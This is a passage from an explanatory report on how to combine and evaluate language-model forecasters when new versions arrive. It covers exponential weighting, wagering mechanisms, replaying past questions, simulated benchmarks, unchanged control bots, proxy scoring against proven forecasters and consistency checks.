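However, the guarantee for newcomers is weak at first. If one model joins at question 200 and the user stops at question 300, the limit from one of Mourtada and Maillard's methods is 14.4 in total, or 0.14 per question the newcomer answered. That is almost as large as a good forecaster's whole Brier score. Reserving a quarter of the starting weight for the newcomer lowers the limit to 2 ln 4 (about 2.8), or 0.028 per question over 100 questions. To justify reserving that weight, the user needs a reason to expect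 the newcomer to be good, such as a strong predecessor.

No published test seems to have used fixed share or sleeping experts to weight language models on live forecasting questions as new versions arrived. Tiwari and colleagues came closest with Local Prediction Pools, one of their flexible methods. It works through the questions in date order and weights each forecaster by the exponential of its total log score on similar past questions from the same source, which amounts to exponential weighting on a selected part of the record. Its Brier score of 0.0732 matched that of their simpler method with shrinkage.

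Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, let language models set their own weights by betting. Each model gives a forecast and a stake, and the stakes become the weights. The payout is

stake × (model's score − score of the others − c × stake)

where c is a constant. A model that expects to beat the others by an amount A earns most by staking A/(2c), so twice the expected advantage gives it twice the weight. A model that expects to do worse should stake nothing. The researchers also show that a simpler betting scheme, in which forecasters reinvest their winnings, can be equivalent to exponential weights.

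In the experiments, a small network learned from past payouts how much each model should stake, using the model's internal state as input. The resulting forecasts were about as accurate as those from methods that set the weights centrally, on question-answering tests and on a forecasting benchmark. This is evidence that weights can adapt to the question. The experiments didn't test replacing a model with a new version, and a user without access to a model's internal state couldn't train the network.

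### Getting evidence about a new version sooner

**Rerunning recent questions.** A user can run a new version on questions that resolved after its training cutoff. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this by replaying Polymarket questions from a chosen past date. The model can read only Reddit posts written before that date, and the system scores its forecast against the outcome and the market price at the time. Because the saved posts never change, the same test can be used for later models on newer questions.

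Running the old version on the same questions reduces the number of questions the test needs. In the worked example, the two models typically differ by 8 points, so the standard deviation of their score differences should be no more than about 0.08. Detecting a difference of 0.01 between them would take about 500 questions, rather than the 785 needed for a comparison with the team. With 200 questions, the estimated effect of the upgrade would have a standard error of 0.006. The user could then add that estimate to the old model's results from 300 live questions.

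This assumes the stated cutoff is right, since contamination would inflate the new version's score more than the old one's. With a fixed set of documents, a version that is better at choosing search terms also gains little from that skill.

A bot can build up a record in weeks if its questions resolve within days, but the user must assume that accuracy on short-term questions carries over to longer-term ones, where new information matters less and general trends matter more. Many short-term questions also depend on the same few events. Even ForecastBench waits 50 days before ranking a new entrant.

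Forecasts about simulated worlds can be scored without waiting for real events. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on a city-building game, a strategy game and a simulated epidemic. The program stops each simulation partway through and gives the model a written report of events so far. It then runs the simulation forward 1,000 times to find the true probability of each event. Comparing the forecast with that probability instead of a single outcome removes almost all the luck from the score.

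The resulting ranking of models correlated at 0.90 with Metaculus's FutureEval ranking and at 0.86 with that of Prophet Arena, another forecasting benchmark. But it also correlated at 0.86 with a general index of model capability. After the researchers controlled for that index, its correlations with the forecasting benchmarks were positive but not statistically significant. The simulations may therefore mostly show that more capable models forecast better, which a user could learn from any broad benchmark. The models also had no search tool in the simulations. A good score could justify a higher starting expectation for a new model, but it can't show whether the finished bot is 0.01 better than its predecessor.

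**Unchanged control bots.** An organizer can enter a few unchanged bots every season. Metaculus kept its standard bots unchanged within a season. Suppose an old bot beat a control by 0.005 last season, and its successor beats the same control by 0.012 this season. The estimated improvement is 0.007. With 300 questions in each season, its standard error is about 0.008, because luck affects both comparisons.

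The calculation assumes that the control's skill stayed the same. If the control's Brier score worsened by 0.004 because its training data went out of date, more than half of the apparent improvement would be false. Using several controls with different training cutoffs helps to detect this, since the older ones should fall behind the newer ones. A control that searches for news may go out of date more slowly, but changes to the search service can affect its score.

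**Agreement with proven forecasters.** Proxy scoring replaces the unknown outcome with a forecast from people or bots who already have good records. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) explains that this proxy is usually the extremized average of a group's forecasts. The new forecaster's score is the squared distance between their probability and the proxy, which the user can calculate immediately.

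The proxy score is also much less noisy than an ordinary Brier score. Suppose two new models typically differ from the proxy by 10 and 14 percentage points, giving average proxy scores of about 0.01 and 0.02. If these differences are independent and follow a bell curve, about 80 questions are enough to detect the gap. Detecting a gap of the same size between these two models with ordinary Brier scores could take as many as 2,350 questions.

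Proxy scores rank forecasters correctly only if the proxy's errors are unrelated to the way the new forecasters disagree with it. If z is the proxy, p the forecast and q the true chance of the event, then

(p − q)² = (p − z)² + (z − q)² + 2(p − z)(z − q)

The middle term is the same for every forecaster, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The last term averages out only under that assumption. Suppose the proxy is 60% and the true chance is 70%. If one model forecasts 70% and another forecasts 50%, they get the same proxy score, although the first is exactly right and the second is 20 points off. A model that copies the proxy's 60% gets a perfect score, although it is 10 points off.

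Proxy scoring is better at identifying poor forecasters than at identifying those who outperform the proven group. Scoring a new language model against other models is also risky, because an error it shares with them would count in its favor. A group of Pros who have not seen the model's forecasts is a safer proxy.

Studies with people have mainly tested whether proxy scores encourage careful forecasts. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment by Atanasov and others on forecasting unlikely events, in which paying people by proxy score improved accuracy about as much as paying them by Brier score. No published study seems to have tested proxy scores for weighting language models in a combined forecast.

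A related shortcut, which researchers have tested on language models, is to check whether a model's forecasts are logically consistent. If a model forecasts a 50% chance of one event and a 40% chance of a second event if the first happens, it should forecast a 20% chance of both. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) found that models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores, though the researchers caution that they tested only a few forecasters. Even a perfectly consistent model can be wrong, so consistency is better used to adjust the starting expectation for a new version than to replace its record.
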